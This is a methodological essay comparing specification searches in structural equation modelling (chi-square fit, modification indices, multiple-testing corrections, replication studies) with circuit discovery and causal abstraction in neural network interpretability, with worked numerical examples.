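# Specification search in causal graph fitting: what structural equation modelling teaches about circuit discovery and causal abstraction

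## Causal graphs as hypotheses about data and about networks

In a specification search, a researcher revises a causal graph until it fits the data well enough. The researcher draws arrows from causes to effects, checks the graph against the data and, if it fits badly, changes an arrow and checks again. The term comes from structural equation modelling (SEM), a set of statistical methods that psychologists, sociologists and ecologists use to test causal hypotheses about measured variables. Since the 1980s, SEM methodologists have studied how these searches produce graphs that fit well but are wrong.

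Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, now run similar searches. Some prune a network to a small subgraph that still produces a given behaviour. Others write down a simple algorithm and look for the parts of the network that hold the algorithm's variables. Whether the warnings and remedies from structural equation modelling apply to this work depends on how similar the searches are, and judging that takes some background in both fields.

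### A path model with three variables

Take three measured variables, X, M and Y, and the hypothesis that X affects M, that M affects Y, and that X has no other route to Y. The graph is X → M → Y. Each arrow, or path, stands for a term in a linear equation:

M = aX + e₁
Y = bM + e₂

The coefficients a and b give the strength of the two effects. They are free parameters, which means that software estimates them from the data. The error terms e₁ and e₂ collect everything else that affects M and Y, and the researcher assumes they are unrelated to X and to each other. The hypothesis also has a fixed parameter that is easy to overlook. The researcher drew no arrow directly from X to Y, which fixes the coefficient for that effect at zero. *Structural Equation Models as Computation Graphs* (van Kesteren and Oberski, 2019) describes every structural equation model this way, as a full list of possible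 parameters plus the restrictions that leave only some of them free.

The equations imply relationships that can be tested against data. If X affects Y only through M, then the covariance of X and Y (how much they vary together) must equal ab times the variance of X. If the variables are standardized, the correlation between X and Y must equal the correlation between X and M times the correlation between M and Y. Newsom's (2025) university handout, *Basic Concepts of Fit*, gives an example in which X and M correlate at 0.3 and M and Y at 0.4. The graph then implies a correlation of 0.12 between X and Y, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would count against the graph.

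Software does this for all the variables at once. The equations yield a model-implied covariance matrix, written Σ(θ), where θ stands for the free parameters. The sample has a covariance matrix of its own, S. Estimation means choosing θ so that Σ(θ) comes as close to S as the graph allows, and the usual measure of closeness is the maximum-likelihood discrepancy

F = log|Σ(θ)| + tr(S Σ(θ)⁻¹) − log|S| − p,

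where p is the number of observed variables, the bars denote a determinant and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. F is zero when the two matrices match and grows as they part. Multiplying its minimum by the sample size less one (some programs use the sample size itself) gives the chi-square statistic. For a correct model, a large sample and roughly normal data, that statistic follows a known distribution, so the researcher can look up how often sampling luck alone would produce a misfit this bad.

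The degrees of freedom determine which distribution applies. Three variables give three variances and three covariances, six numbers in all. The model estimates five parameters: a, b, the variance of X and the variances of the two error terms. The one remaining degree of freedom corresponds to the missing arrow from X to Y. If the researcher draws that arrow, the model has six parameters for six numbers and can reproduce any covariance matrix. Its chi-square is then zero and there is nothing left to test, because a path model's testable claims come from the arrows it omits.

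The online textbook chapter *Global Estimation* fits this graph to 90 observations from Californian wildfire sites. The hypothesis is that the age of a stand of plants affects how severely it burns, and that severity affects plant cover afterwards. The standardized coefficients are 0.454 and −0.437, so the graph implies a correlation of −0.198 between age and cover. The sample correlation differs from this by about 0.15, calculated from the chapter's residual statistics. Chi-square is 3.297 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.069. *Global Estimation* accepts the fit as adequate.

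The acceptance is fairly weak. The root mean square error of approximation in the same output is 0.160, above the chapter's own limit of 0.10 for an acceptable value. Chi-square also grows with sample size. If 180 observations had produced the same covariances, the statistic would have been about 6.6 and the p-value about 0.01, and the same graph would have been rejected.

### Changing the graph until it fits

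A researcher whose model fails can give up the theory or amend the graph. *Model Specification and Model Identification*, a chapter from another teaching text, uses the term specification search for a series of such amendments and distinguishes two directions. A forward search starts from a sparse graph and frees parameters one at a time. A backward search starts from a dense graph and deletes paths that are not statistically significant. The set of changes allowed in a search is its search family, and the final graph is the respecified model.

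The chapter's example concerns anxious children. In the starting graph, parents' anxiety and perfectionism lead to over-controlling parenting, which leads to anxiety in the child. The graph leaves a gap of 0.272 between the observed and the implied correlation of parental anxiety with child anxiety, well above the 0.10 that analysts often treat as large. Adding a direct path from one to the other brings chi-square down to 0.397 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.53. (Software usually suggests such additions through modification indices, which estimate how far chi-square would fall if one fixed parameter were free.)

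The respecified model passes easily, but it was tested on the same data used to choose the new arrow, so the 0.53 is much weaker evidence than it would have been for a graph drawn in advance. The chapter therefore classes the result as exploratory and recommends checking it on other samples. It also notes that a double-headed arrow between the two anxieties, representing an unexplained covariance, would have fitted just as well, and gives a theoretical reason for preferring the causal arrow.

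### A transformer as a graph

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their results back to it: attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks that transform the information at a single position. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automating circuit search, explains that each component can affect every later one because they all write to a shared stream.

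The components and the connections between them form the network's computational graph. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is still a standard test case in interpretability research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the number of its edges at about 32,000. The number is large because every head has three inputs (its query, key and value) and every earlier component feeds all three. The network's architecture determines which components are connected, but the researcher chooses the level of detail and can also represent individual neurons as nodes or use a separate node for each token position.

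The phrase "computation graph" can mislead here, because such a graph does not always show the causal structure being studied. When van Kesteren and Oberski draw a structural equation model as a computation graph, the nodes are steps in the statistician's calculation of the misfit F, and the arrows show which steps feed into which. A transformer's computational graph is a causal graph, because the computation is itself the object of study.

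To study a behaviour, researchers first need a task and a score. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose sentences that break off just before a name. For example, Mary and John visit a shop, and John then hands a drink to someone. GPT-2 small should supply "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The score is the logit difference, which is the network's raw output for the right name minus its raw output for the wrong one. It averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

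The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. It uses a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the stored value, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching a component that carries the identity of the landmark will move the output. Patching cannot detect components that carry only information the two prompts share, such as one that registers only that the sentence is in English.

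The direction of the patch also matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If a behaviour requires both A and B, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring one restores the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect, so both can appear unimportant. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in practice. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead.

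Patching a component on one pair of prompts gives one number, the patched score minus the clean score. Researchers want to know about the behaviour in general, so they average this difference over many pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the average as a sample estimate of the component's expected effect over a distribution of prompts. Described this way, circuit work has the same statistical form as SEM, except that the sampled units are prompts rather than people or plots of burnt land.

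### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computational graph that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. The main test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with an uninformative value. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lists zero, an average over many inputs, and the value from a corrupted prompt as options.

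Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. With the other heads set to their average activations over sentences containing three unrelated names, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full network's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance. Conmy and colleagues instead compare whole output distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. A third convention, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows, puts the score on a fixed scale:

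faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty score) / (full network's score − empty score),

where the empty score is what remains after ablating every node. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 that it does no better than nothing.

The whole network, taken as its own circuit, has a faithfulness score of exactly 1. It corresponds to a path model with every arrow included, which fits perfectly but tests nothing. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes how faithfulness rises quickly as a circuit grows, then reaches 1 only after many less important edges are added. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the circuit's size is reported with it.

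Size in turn depends on which components the analyst counts. The 26 heads make up 1.1% of the network's pairs of head and token position, but that figure leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues kept all of these running throughout, and when they knocked out every block after the first layer, the network could no longer do the task. Their 87% is therefore the result for the 26 heads plus the MLP blocks, which were never candidates for removal in the search.

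### Matching an algorithm to a network

A circuit identifies which parts of a network matter for a behaviour but does not by itself explain what they compute. Causal abstraction tries to explain this by comparing the network with a simple algorithm written as a causal graph. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables has the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network's activations. An alignment map defines this correspondence by assigning part of the activations to each of the algorithm's variables.

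Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then checks whether the two variables are equal. The question is whether a given network solves the task this way.

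The test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the result compared to the algorithm's output under the same intervention. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Its first pair matches and its second does not, so the algorithm's answer is False. The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair does not match. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but sets its first variable to the value from the source. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the answer changes to True. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, replacing the activations of the neurons aligned with the first variable with their activations from the source run. If the network's answer also changes to True, the alignment has passed one trial.

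Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one variable. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, and it passes every trial.

Scores below 100% are harder to interpret. Suppose that a network solves the task perfectly, and that a researcher aligns the first variable with neurons that have no influence on the output, so no swap changes the network's answer. This worthless alignment would still score 56%, because the algorithm also predicts no change whenever base and source agree on whether the first pair matches, which happens in five cases out of nine if all shapes are equally likely.

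### The correspondences

The three kinds of work line up as follows.

| | Structural equation modelling | Circuit discovery | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A graph of paths among measured variables, with the missing paths fixed at zero | A subgraph of the network's computational graph | An algorithm, together with an alignment map |
| Data | A covariance matrix from a sample of people, sites or other cases | Network outputs on a sample of clean and corrupted prompts | Network outputs after swaps between base and source inputs |
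| Fit measure | Discrepancy between sample and model-implied matrices, tested as chi-square | Faithfulness, for example the share of the logit difference that survives ablation | Interchange intervention accuracy |
| Allowed change | Freeing or fixing a path or a covariance | Removing or restoring an edge or a component | Changing the algorithm, or the activations aligned with a variable |

Most automated circuit discovery resembles backward search in SEM. It starts with all the edges and deletes those whose removal barely worsens the fit. In causal abstraction, researchers can adjust both the algorithm and the map between it and the network, and they now mostly search over the map.

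### Where the likeness stops

In SEM, the arrows are in doubt. Newsom takes three variables, A, B and C, whose correlations are 0.3 for A with B, 0.4 for B with C and 0.12 for A with C, and checks nine possible causal graphs against them. Three fit perfectly: the chain from A through B to C, the same chain backwards, and the graph in which B causes both of the others. More data of the same kind could never distinguish them. This problem hardly arises with a transformer, because computation runs from earlier layers to later ones and the code shows which component feeds which. Smaller questions about structure remain, such as whether one head affects another directly or through a third, but patching single paths between components can usually settle them.

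The second major advantage of studying networks is that researchers can intervene on them directly. The wildfire model holds fire severity constant only by statistical adjustment, since nobody can burn the same hillside again at a different severity. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing one activation and keeping everything upstream identical. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, and argue that hypotheses about networks can be tested to the highest experimental standard. They are right that these interventions are precise, but the meaning of an intervention can still be unclear. Setting an activation to zero or to an average may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Partly for this reason, Conmy and colleagues prefer to use values from other prompts, but they found that their results depended heavily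 on the choice of corrupted data.

Network researchers can often reduce sampling error by generating more prompts. The wildfire study had 90 observations, while Wang and colleagues could generate as many sentences as they liked from 15 templates. But computation limits how many prompts researchers can use. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the network per edge and per prompt for exact scores, or about 64 million runs for GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts. And a larger sample from the same 15 templates improves the estimate only for those templates.

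One advantage of SEM is that chi-square has a reference distribution, so an analyst knows how much misfit to expect from a correct model. Faithfulness scores usually lack one. Almost any edge in a network has some small effect, so a sparse circuit is nearly always false as an exact claim, and no general rule determines whether a faithfulness score of 87% is close enough.

The remaining uncertainty about a network is therefore mostly about which of its parts matter for a behaviour and what those parts represent. Knowing the wiring gives limited help with the second question. The circuit of Wang and colleagues contains induction heads, a type of attention head that earlier researchers had identified as continuing repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, such a head helps to predict B after the next A. In the sentences about Mary and John, the output of these heads instead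 signals where the repeated name first occurred, and later heads use that signal to avoid the name.

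## How modification indices suggest changes to a model

The graph of anxious parents and children had so few variables that its missing arrow was easy to find. Larger models leave out dozens or hundreds of possible paths and covariances. Researchers usually decide which to consider adding by using the modification index, which estimates how much chi-square would fall if a fixed parameter were freed. *Model Modification* (Sörbom, 1989) gave the index its present form. Software can calculate it for every fixed parameter after fitting the model once.

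### The slope at zero

In the graph X → M → Y, the missing arrow is a coefficient c that the model fixes at zero:

Y = bM + cX + e₂, with c = 0.

Maximum-likelihood estimation chooses the values of the free parameters that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the data. At the maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero in the direction of every free parameter. The slope in the direction of c, written G, can be nonzero because the software did not adjust c. If G is positive, raising c above zero would improve the fit.

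How much it would improve depends also on the curvature, v. Near c = 0, the log-likelihood changes by roughly

Gc − ½vc².

This expression is largest at c = G/v, where it equals G²/2v. Chi-square falls by twice the rise in log-likelihood, which gives two statistics:

modification index = G²/v
expected parameter change = G/v

The expected parameter change estimates the value that c would take if it were free. Saris, Satorra and Sörbom introduced it in 1987. Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen (2025), in *Evaluating Local Model Misspecification with Modification Indices in Bayesian Structural Equation Modeling*, give both formulas, along with the one for the curvature:

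v = r − QP⁻¹Q′

r is the curvature for c when everything else is held fixed, P contains the curvatures for the free parameters, and Q contains the terms that link c to them. The subtraction accounts for how b and the other free parameters would shift if c changed. Sörbom improved on the index in LISREL V, an SEM program of the early 1980s, by allowing for these shifts.

Statisticians call G the score, and G²/v is a score test, also called a Lagrange multiplier test. If c is zero and the rest of the model is correct, only sampling error moves G away from zero, and v is the variance of that error. In large samples the index then follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples.

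Two other tests address the same question. As Brown and Templin (2020), in *Modification indices for diagnostic classification models*, explain, a likelihood ratio test requires fitting the model both with and without the extra parameter, and a Wald test requires fitting the larger model. A score test needs only the smaller one, so a single fit is enough to rank every candidate. (Attribution scores for the edges of a neural network use a similar shortcut.)

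### One missing arrow at three sample sizes

Suppose that X, M and Y are standardized, and that X and M correlate at 0.5, M and Y at 0.5, and X and Y at 0.40. The fitted values of a and b are both 0.5, and the error variance of Y is 0.75. The graph therefore implies a correlation of 0.25 between X and Y, which is 0.15 too low.

With N observations, the slope is G = N × 0.15/0.75 = 0.2N. The curvature for c alone is N/0.75, or about 1.33N, and allowing for shifts in b removes 0.33N, so v = N. The modification index is therefore (0.2N)²/N = 0.04N, and the expected parameter change is 0.2N/N = 0.20. Both estimates are good in this case, since refitting the model with the arrow gives c = 0.20 exactly, lowers b to 0.4 and reduces chi-square by 0.041N.

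The index is 2 in a sample of 50, 8 in a sample of 200 and 80 in a sample of 2,000. A researcher using the critical value of 3.84 would leave the arrow out of the smallest study and add it in the other two, even though the correlations are identical in all three. In a sample of 10,000, even a missing effect of 0.02, too small to matter for most purposes, would produce a significant index of 4. The index depends on both the size of the error and the size of the sample, while the expected change measures only the error.

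The expected change has a sampling error of its own, which Saris, Satorra and van der Veld (2009), in *Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?*, recover from a simple relationship: the modification index is the square of the expected change divided by its standard error. In this example the standard error is 1/√N. They also calculate the test's power, meaning the probability that it would detect an error of a given size. They suggest 0.1 as the smallest standardized path worth detecting and count power above 0.75 as high. Applied to the three samples, their method gives these results:

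| Sample size | Modification index | Expected change | 95% interval | Power to detect 0.1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.48 | 0.11 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.29 | Misspecified |
| 2,000 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.99 | Depends on the expected change |

At N = 50 the test would probably miss an effect of 0.1, so a non-significant index is no evidence that the arrow is absent. At N = 2,000 the test would detect even unimportant effects, so the researcher has to judge whether an effect of 0.20 matters. A non-significant index would be a good reason to leave the arrow out if the test had high power.

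The conclusion at N = 200 relies on the argument that if a test with low power still gives a significant result, the error must be real. That is reasonable for one arrow chosen in advance, but less convincing for the largest of many indices, because a greater share of significant results are false positives when power is low.

Saris, Satorra and van der Veld tried the method on a model of the school careers of 383 Dutch pupils. Three of the omitted paths had significant modification indices but expected changes below 0.01, so they left those paths out. Other omissions were serious, and they revised the model until chi-square was 3.88 on five degrees of freedom. The model was then acceptable by every conventional measure, but for several of the remaining omitted paths the test had too little power to show whether they belonged in it.

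Like sample size, the strength of other relationships among the variables is an irrelevant influence on the index. If X and M correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same missing effect of 0.20 would give an index of about 2 at N = 200, because M would already carry most of the information in X. Saris, Satorra and van der Veld demonstrate a similar effect with a model that wrongly omits a covariance of 0.2 between two error terms. With 400 observations, the chi-square test had reasonable power to reject the model only when a different, correctly specified path was stronger than 0.8.

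### When the two statistics point to different changes

Because the index divides the expected change by its standard error, it can rank candidates differently from the expected change alone. If one parameter has an expected change of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.01, and another has an expected change of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.10, their indices are (0.05/0.01)² = 25 and (0.30/0.10)² = 9. A search guided by the index would free the first, although the second is probably the larger misspecification.

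In 1989 Kaplan compared the modification index with the expected change on the Wisconsin status attainment model, a sociological model of how family background and schooling affect later occupations. Parameters with large modification indices tended to make little substantive sense, while those with large expected changes were ones a sociologist might find interesting. This evidence is limited because it comes from two versions of one model and depends on a judgement about what is plausible. Ranking by expected change can also mislead, because a parameter with a large standard error can have a large expected change by chance. In simulations, Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen found that the largest modification index located an omitted parameter more reliably than the largest standardized expected change.

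The expected change must be standardized because its raw value depends on units. An effect of income looks a thousand times larger if the analyst records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Kaplan proposed a partly standardized version, and Chou and Bentler later proposed the fully standardized one that Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen use.

Saris, Satorra and Sörbom meant the modification index and the expected change to be read together. If both are large, the researcher should free the parameter. If the index is significant but the expected change is small, the researcher should keep the parameter fixed, since the significance is probably due to a big sample. If the expected change is large but the index is not significant, the researcher should run a power analysis. They gave no cutoff for a large expected change, though Kaplan used 0.10.

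### Adding parameters one at a time

A forward search begins with the researcher's original model. The software fits the model and lists the modification indices, and the researcher looks at the largest. If it exceeds the critical value and its parameter makes theoretical sense, the researcher frees that parameter and refits the model. If the parameter makes no theoretical sense, the researcher moves on to the next largest index. Each refit changes all the indices, so the researcher then works from a new list. The search ends when no remaining parameter both has a significant index and makes theoretical sense.

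Kenny (2011) works through a search of this kind in *Respecification of Latent Variable Models*. In the original study, students imagined seeing a man who seemed either blind or drunk lying on the ground in the subway, and answered questions about their reactions. The model contains latent variables, or factors, which nobody measures directly. Sympathy, for example, affects the answers to three questions, and the coefficient for each effect is called a loading.

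The measurement part of the model, which links the factors to the questions, had a chi-square of 81.63 on 56 degrees of freedom. The largest index, 16.1, was for a covariance between an error term and the helping factor. Kenny instead freed a loading with an index of 10.6, because it made sense to let the helping factor affect answers about concern for the man. Chi-square fell to 58.89 and the p-value rose from 0.014 to 0.335. The fall of 22.7 was more than twice the predicted 10.6, so the approximation can be very inaccurate.

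Some programs save time by not refitting the model after each added parameter. *Can Specification Searches Be Useful for Hypothesis Generation?* (Green and Thompson, 2010) describes an incremental method that picks the first parameter in the usual way, then tests it jointly with each remaining candidate. Subtracting the first parameter's index from the joint statistic gives the second parameter's contribution. The paper compares this method with full refitting on a covariance matrix from 3,694 hospital employees. Both methods chose the same first four parameters, but in a different order, and their choices differed more at later steps.

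The same data show that a significance rule does little to limit a search in a large sample. The starting model had a chi-square of 3,215 on 177 degrees of freedom. Four additions reduced it to 1,825, eight to 1,397 and twelve to 1,177. The last four reduced chi-square by an average of 55 each, far more than the 3.84 needed for significance, so under the rule the search would continue. Even in simulated samples of 200, with a restricted set of candidates, only 37 searches in 1,000 ran out of significant parameters before making eight additions. In practice, researchers often stop when they lose patience or when the overall fit is acceptable.

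### Deleting parameters one at a time

A backward search starts with every candidate free and uses the Wald test, which divides a parameter's estimate by its standard error and squares the result. In the example at N = 200, the arrow from X to Y has a Wald statistic of about 8.3 when it is included in the model, close to its modification index of 8. The researcher repeatedly deletes the candidate with the smallest statistic and refits the model until every remaining candidate is significant.

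This procedure works only if the data can support the full starting model. The three-variable graph with all three arrows has no degrees of freedom left, so adding another parameter, such as a covariance between the errors of M and Y, would leave it without a unique solution. Green and Thompson describe a two-stage compromise for such cases, in which the researcher adds parameters in a forward search, then uses Wald tests to remove those that later additions have made unnecessary.

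### Choosing the search family

Before either kind of search, someone has to decide which parameters are candidates, and researchers often leave this choice to the software. The R package lavaan prints an index for every fixed parameter by default and can sort the list from largest to smallest. The statistics program SAS ranks path coefficients separately from covariances between error terms, which at least prevents one kind from filling the top of the list.

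Green and Thompson recommend a smaller family, limited to parameters that the researcher could interpret. Their hospital model has 21 questionnaire measures and seven factors. The small family contains 55 loadings of measures on factors that were not supposed to affect them and 14 paths between factors, for a total of 69 parameters. The large family adds 109 covariances between error terms, which brings the total to 178. They left these covariances out of the small family because researchers often free them to improve the fit without any conceptual reason.

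Researchers can add a great many parameters this way. *Impact of Measurement Model Modification on Structural Parameter Integrity* (Fan, 2010) cites a 1988 study by Newcomb and Bentler that added 77 error covariances before testing the relationships of interest. Kenny's rules would make this harder, because a researcher must have a theoretical reason for letting two errors correlate and must then do the same for every other pair to which that reason applies.

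### The cost of testing many candidates

The family's size also determines how many false positives to expect. If all 69 parameters in the small family were zero and the rest of the model were correct, testing each at the 0.05 level would produce about 3.5 significant indices on average, and the same calculation for the large family gives about nine. A forward search makes this worse because it picks the largest index, which is the one most likely to be inflated by chance.

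Kenny's example has the same problem on a small scale. After revising the loadings, Kenny tested four omitted paths and added the only significant one, which ran from the man's condition to helping and had a z-value of −2.34. A joint test of all four paths gave a chi-square of 8.07 on four degrees of freedom, not significant at the 0.05 level. The added path may well be real, since people plausibly prefer helping a blind man to helping a drunk one, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than its z-value suggests.

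In *Control of Type-I Errors with Multiple Tests of Constraints*, Green and Babyak (1997) argue that unrestricted exploration seldom produces meaningful models, and that stricter tests are useful because they force researchers to limit their searches. The opposing view is that exploration is supposed to find relevant parameters, and stricter tests get in the way. Among other methods, Green and Babyak demonstrate the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 69 candidates, this lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.0007 and raises the critical value from 3.84 to about 11.4.

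In 1999 Hancock proposed a sequential procedure based on Scheffé's method from the analysis of variance, which guards against false positives across every comparison the data might prompt. Cribbie (2000) quotes Hancock's warning that model modifications tempt a researcher to "trade the hat of hypothesis confirmer for that of the hypothesis explorer". Protection this broad can require a high threshold. Covering every possible combination of 69 parameters at once requires a threshold of about 89, the critical value of chi-square on 69 degrees of freedom.

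Green, Thompson and Babyak (1998), in *A Monte Carlo Investigation of Methods for Controlling Type I Errors*, simulated searches with three kinds of threshold. Testing every parameter at 0.05 gave too many false positives, and a simultaneous procedure was too strict. The Bonferroni correction came closest to the intended error rate, especially when they adjusted it at each step for the number of parameters still under test.

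Any such correction makes the search more likely to miss real parameters. If the correlations in the three-variable example held in the population, a sample of 200 would detect the missing arrow about 81% of the time with a threshold of 3.84, but only 29% of the time with 11.4. *Multiplicity Control in Structural Equation Modeling* (Cribbie, 2007) reports a proportionally larger loss in a simulated model with 30 tests. With samples of 200, the tests detected 53% of the real effects on average without correction and 8% with Bonferroni. With samples of 1,000, the figures were nearly 100% and 91%. Cribbie tested paths hypothesized in advance, not ones suggested by modification indices, but the trade-off is the same.

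Cribbie prefers to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the parameters that pass. The usual procedure ranks k p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by k. That parameter passes, along with all those ranked before it. In the samples of 200, this procedure detected 35% of the real effects. When Cribbie added 12 scattered false paths to the model, the chance of accepting at least one was 62% without correction, 21% with false discovery rate control and 7% with Bonferroni. For a search meant to generate hypotheses for a later study, false discovery rate control seems a sensible compromise, since the later study can rule out a few false paths but cannot recover a real one that the search missed.

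None of these corrections helps when the rest of the model is wrong. Suppose X has a direct effect on Y and the errors of M and Y are uncorrelated. In a model without the direct arrow, the modification index for the covariance between those errors is also 0.04N. At N = 2,000 the index is therefore 80, well above the Bonferroni threshold, even though the true covariance is zero. A researcher who freed the covariance would get a perfect fit, but would estimate the covariance as −0.30 and b as 0.8, twice its true value.

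Green and Thompson call this an error due to misspecification and say it would occur even with data on the whole population. They suggest that backward searches may be less prone to it because they start with all the candidates in the model. A backward search isn't possible in this example because the direct arrow and the covariance can't both be estimated from three variables.

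## How often model searches find the right structure

A false covariance can improve a model's fit as much as a true path, so a good final fit does not show that a search has found the right structure. To measure how often searches succeed, methodologists generate data from a known model, start the search from a version of that model with some relationships missing or wrong, and check whether the search restores the original.

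MacCallum published an influential test of this kind in 1986, and Silvia and MacCallum published another in 1988. The results were discouraging, and Cribbie (2000), in *Evaluating the importance of individual parameters in structural equation modeling*, cites both as evidence that the modification index is an unreliable guide to where a model is wrong. Searches did better when the sample was large, the starting model was close to the true one, only sensible changes were allowed, and the search continued after the fit first became acceptable.

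Continuing a search past the first acceptable chi-square helps because, with a small sample, the test often fails to reject a model that still lacks a real path. But it is hard to notice when a search has gone too far, because superfluous parameters barely affect fit. In one of Cribbie's simulations, the fitted model had ten covariances between factors, three of which were actually zero, and the root mean square error of approximation still averaged 0.014, an excellent value.

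A researcher can collect more data, narrow the family of models and search for longer, but cannot check whether the starting model is close to the truth, and usually the search began because that model fitted badly. This may explain why the evidence on search methods is mixed. Chou and Bentler reported good results in 1990 for a score test of several parameters at once, but Hutchinson found in 1993 that the same kind of test performed poorly for most types of error. In 2002 Chou and Bentler also got satisfactory results using Wald tests to find the paths between factors, but Fan points out that they assumed the measurement part of the model was correct and the causal order of the factors was known.

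### Ten samples at each of eight sizes

With real data nobody knows the true model, but a researcher can still check whether a search makes the same changes in different samples. MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz (1992), in *Model Modifications in Covariance Structure Analysis*, tested this on two large data sets, one of them from the hospital questionnaire, with 3,694 employees. They ran a forward search on all the employees and noted the first four changes to the model. Then they drew ten samples at each of eight sizes, repeated the search in every sample and compared its first four changes with those from the full data set.

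| Sample size | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 325 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in which all four changes matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Individual changes that matched | 30% | 38% | 40% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 82% |

The first row of percentages shows their result. None of the 40 searches in samples of 250 or fewer produced the same four changes as the search in the full data set, and four in ten searches still produced different changes when the sample size was 1,200. Many published models are based on samples of a few hundred, so these figures are a reason not to treat a respecified model as established.

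The percentages are rough because there were only ten samples of each size. Six matches in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. The comparison also favours the larger samples, because a sample of 1,200 employees includes nearly a third of the data set that supplied the benchmark. The trend is still clear, and Hutchinson's 1998 extension of the study also found that modifications were inconsistent unless the sample was very large or the model was large.

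Cross-validation results were also erratic, and MacCallum and colleagues concluded that researchers should be sceptical of models produced by specification searches. They preferred that researchers write down several plausible models in advance and compare them.

### Can a search at least suggest hypotheses?

Requiring all four changes to match means that a search that finds three counts as a complete failure, although those three would still help a researcher looking for ideas to test in a new study. Green and Thompson therefore rescored the 1992 results one change at a time, which gives the second row of percentages. The rate rises from 30% in samples of 100 to 82% in samples of 1,200. They judged that in samples below about 250, searches might be too inaccurate even for exploration.

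For a larger test, they then treated the covariance matrix of the hospital data as the population and generated 1,000 samples at each of four sizes. They ran the incremental forward search twice on every sample, once with the small family of 69 parameters and once with the large family of 178. In the population, the first four parameters added were the same for both families, and all were loadings of questionnaire measures on factors that were not supposed to affect them.

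| Measure of agreement | Family | N = 200 | N = 500 | N = 800 | N = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the sample's first four changes match the population's first four | 69 | 17% | 46% | 67% | 78% |
| | 178 | 6% | 21% | 32% | 39% |
| Share of the sample's first four that are among the population's first four | 69 | 65% | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| | 178 | 52% | 70% | 77% | 81% |
| Share of the population's first four that appear in the sample's first eight | 69 | 82% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
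| | 178 | 69% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Share of the sample's first four that are among the population's first twelve | 69 | 80% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| | 178 | 63% | 79% | 84% | 86% |

On the strict standard, the results are at least as poor as those of 1992. The large family, which is about the size of the one MacCallum and colleagues used, gave a complete match only 39% of the time with 1,200 observations. Their 60% was probably somewhat lucky. If the true rate were 39%, ten samples would give six or more matches about 15% of the time.

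Restricting the family doubled the rate of complete matches in samples of 1,200, from 39% to 78%. A search over 69 parameters with 500 observations also did better than a search over 178 with 1,200. Most researchers would find it easier to exclude changes they could never interpret than to recruit 700 more people. They may hesitate because a larger family usually leads to a better final fit, but Green and Thompson argue that this improvement is likely to be illusory and to disappear in a new sample.

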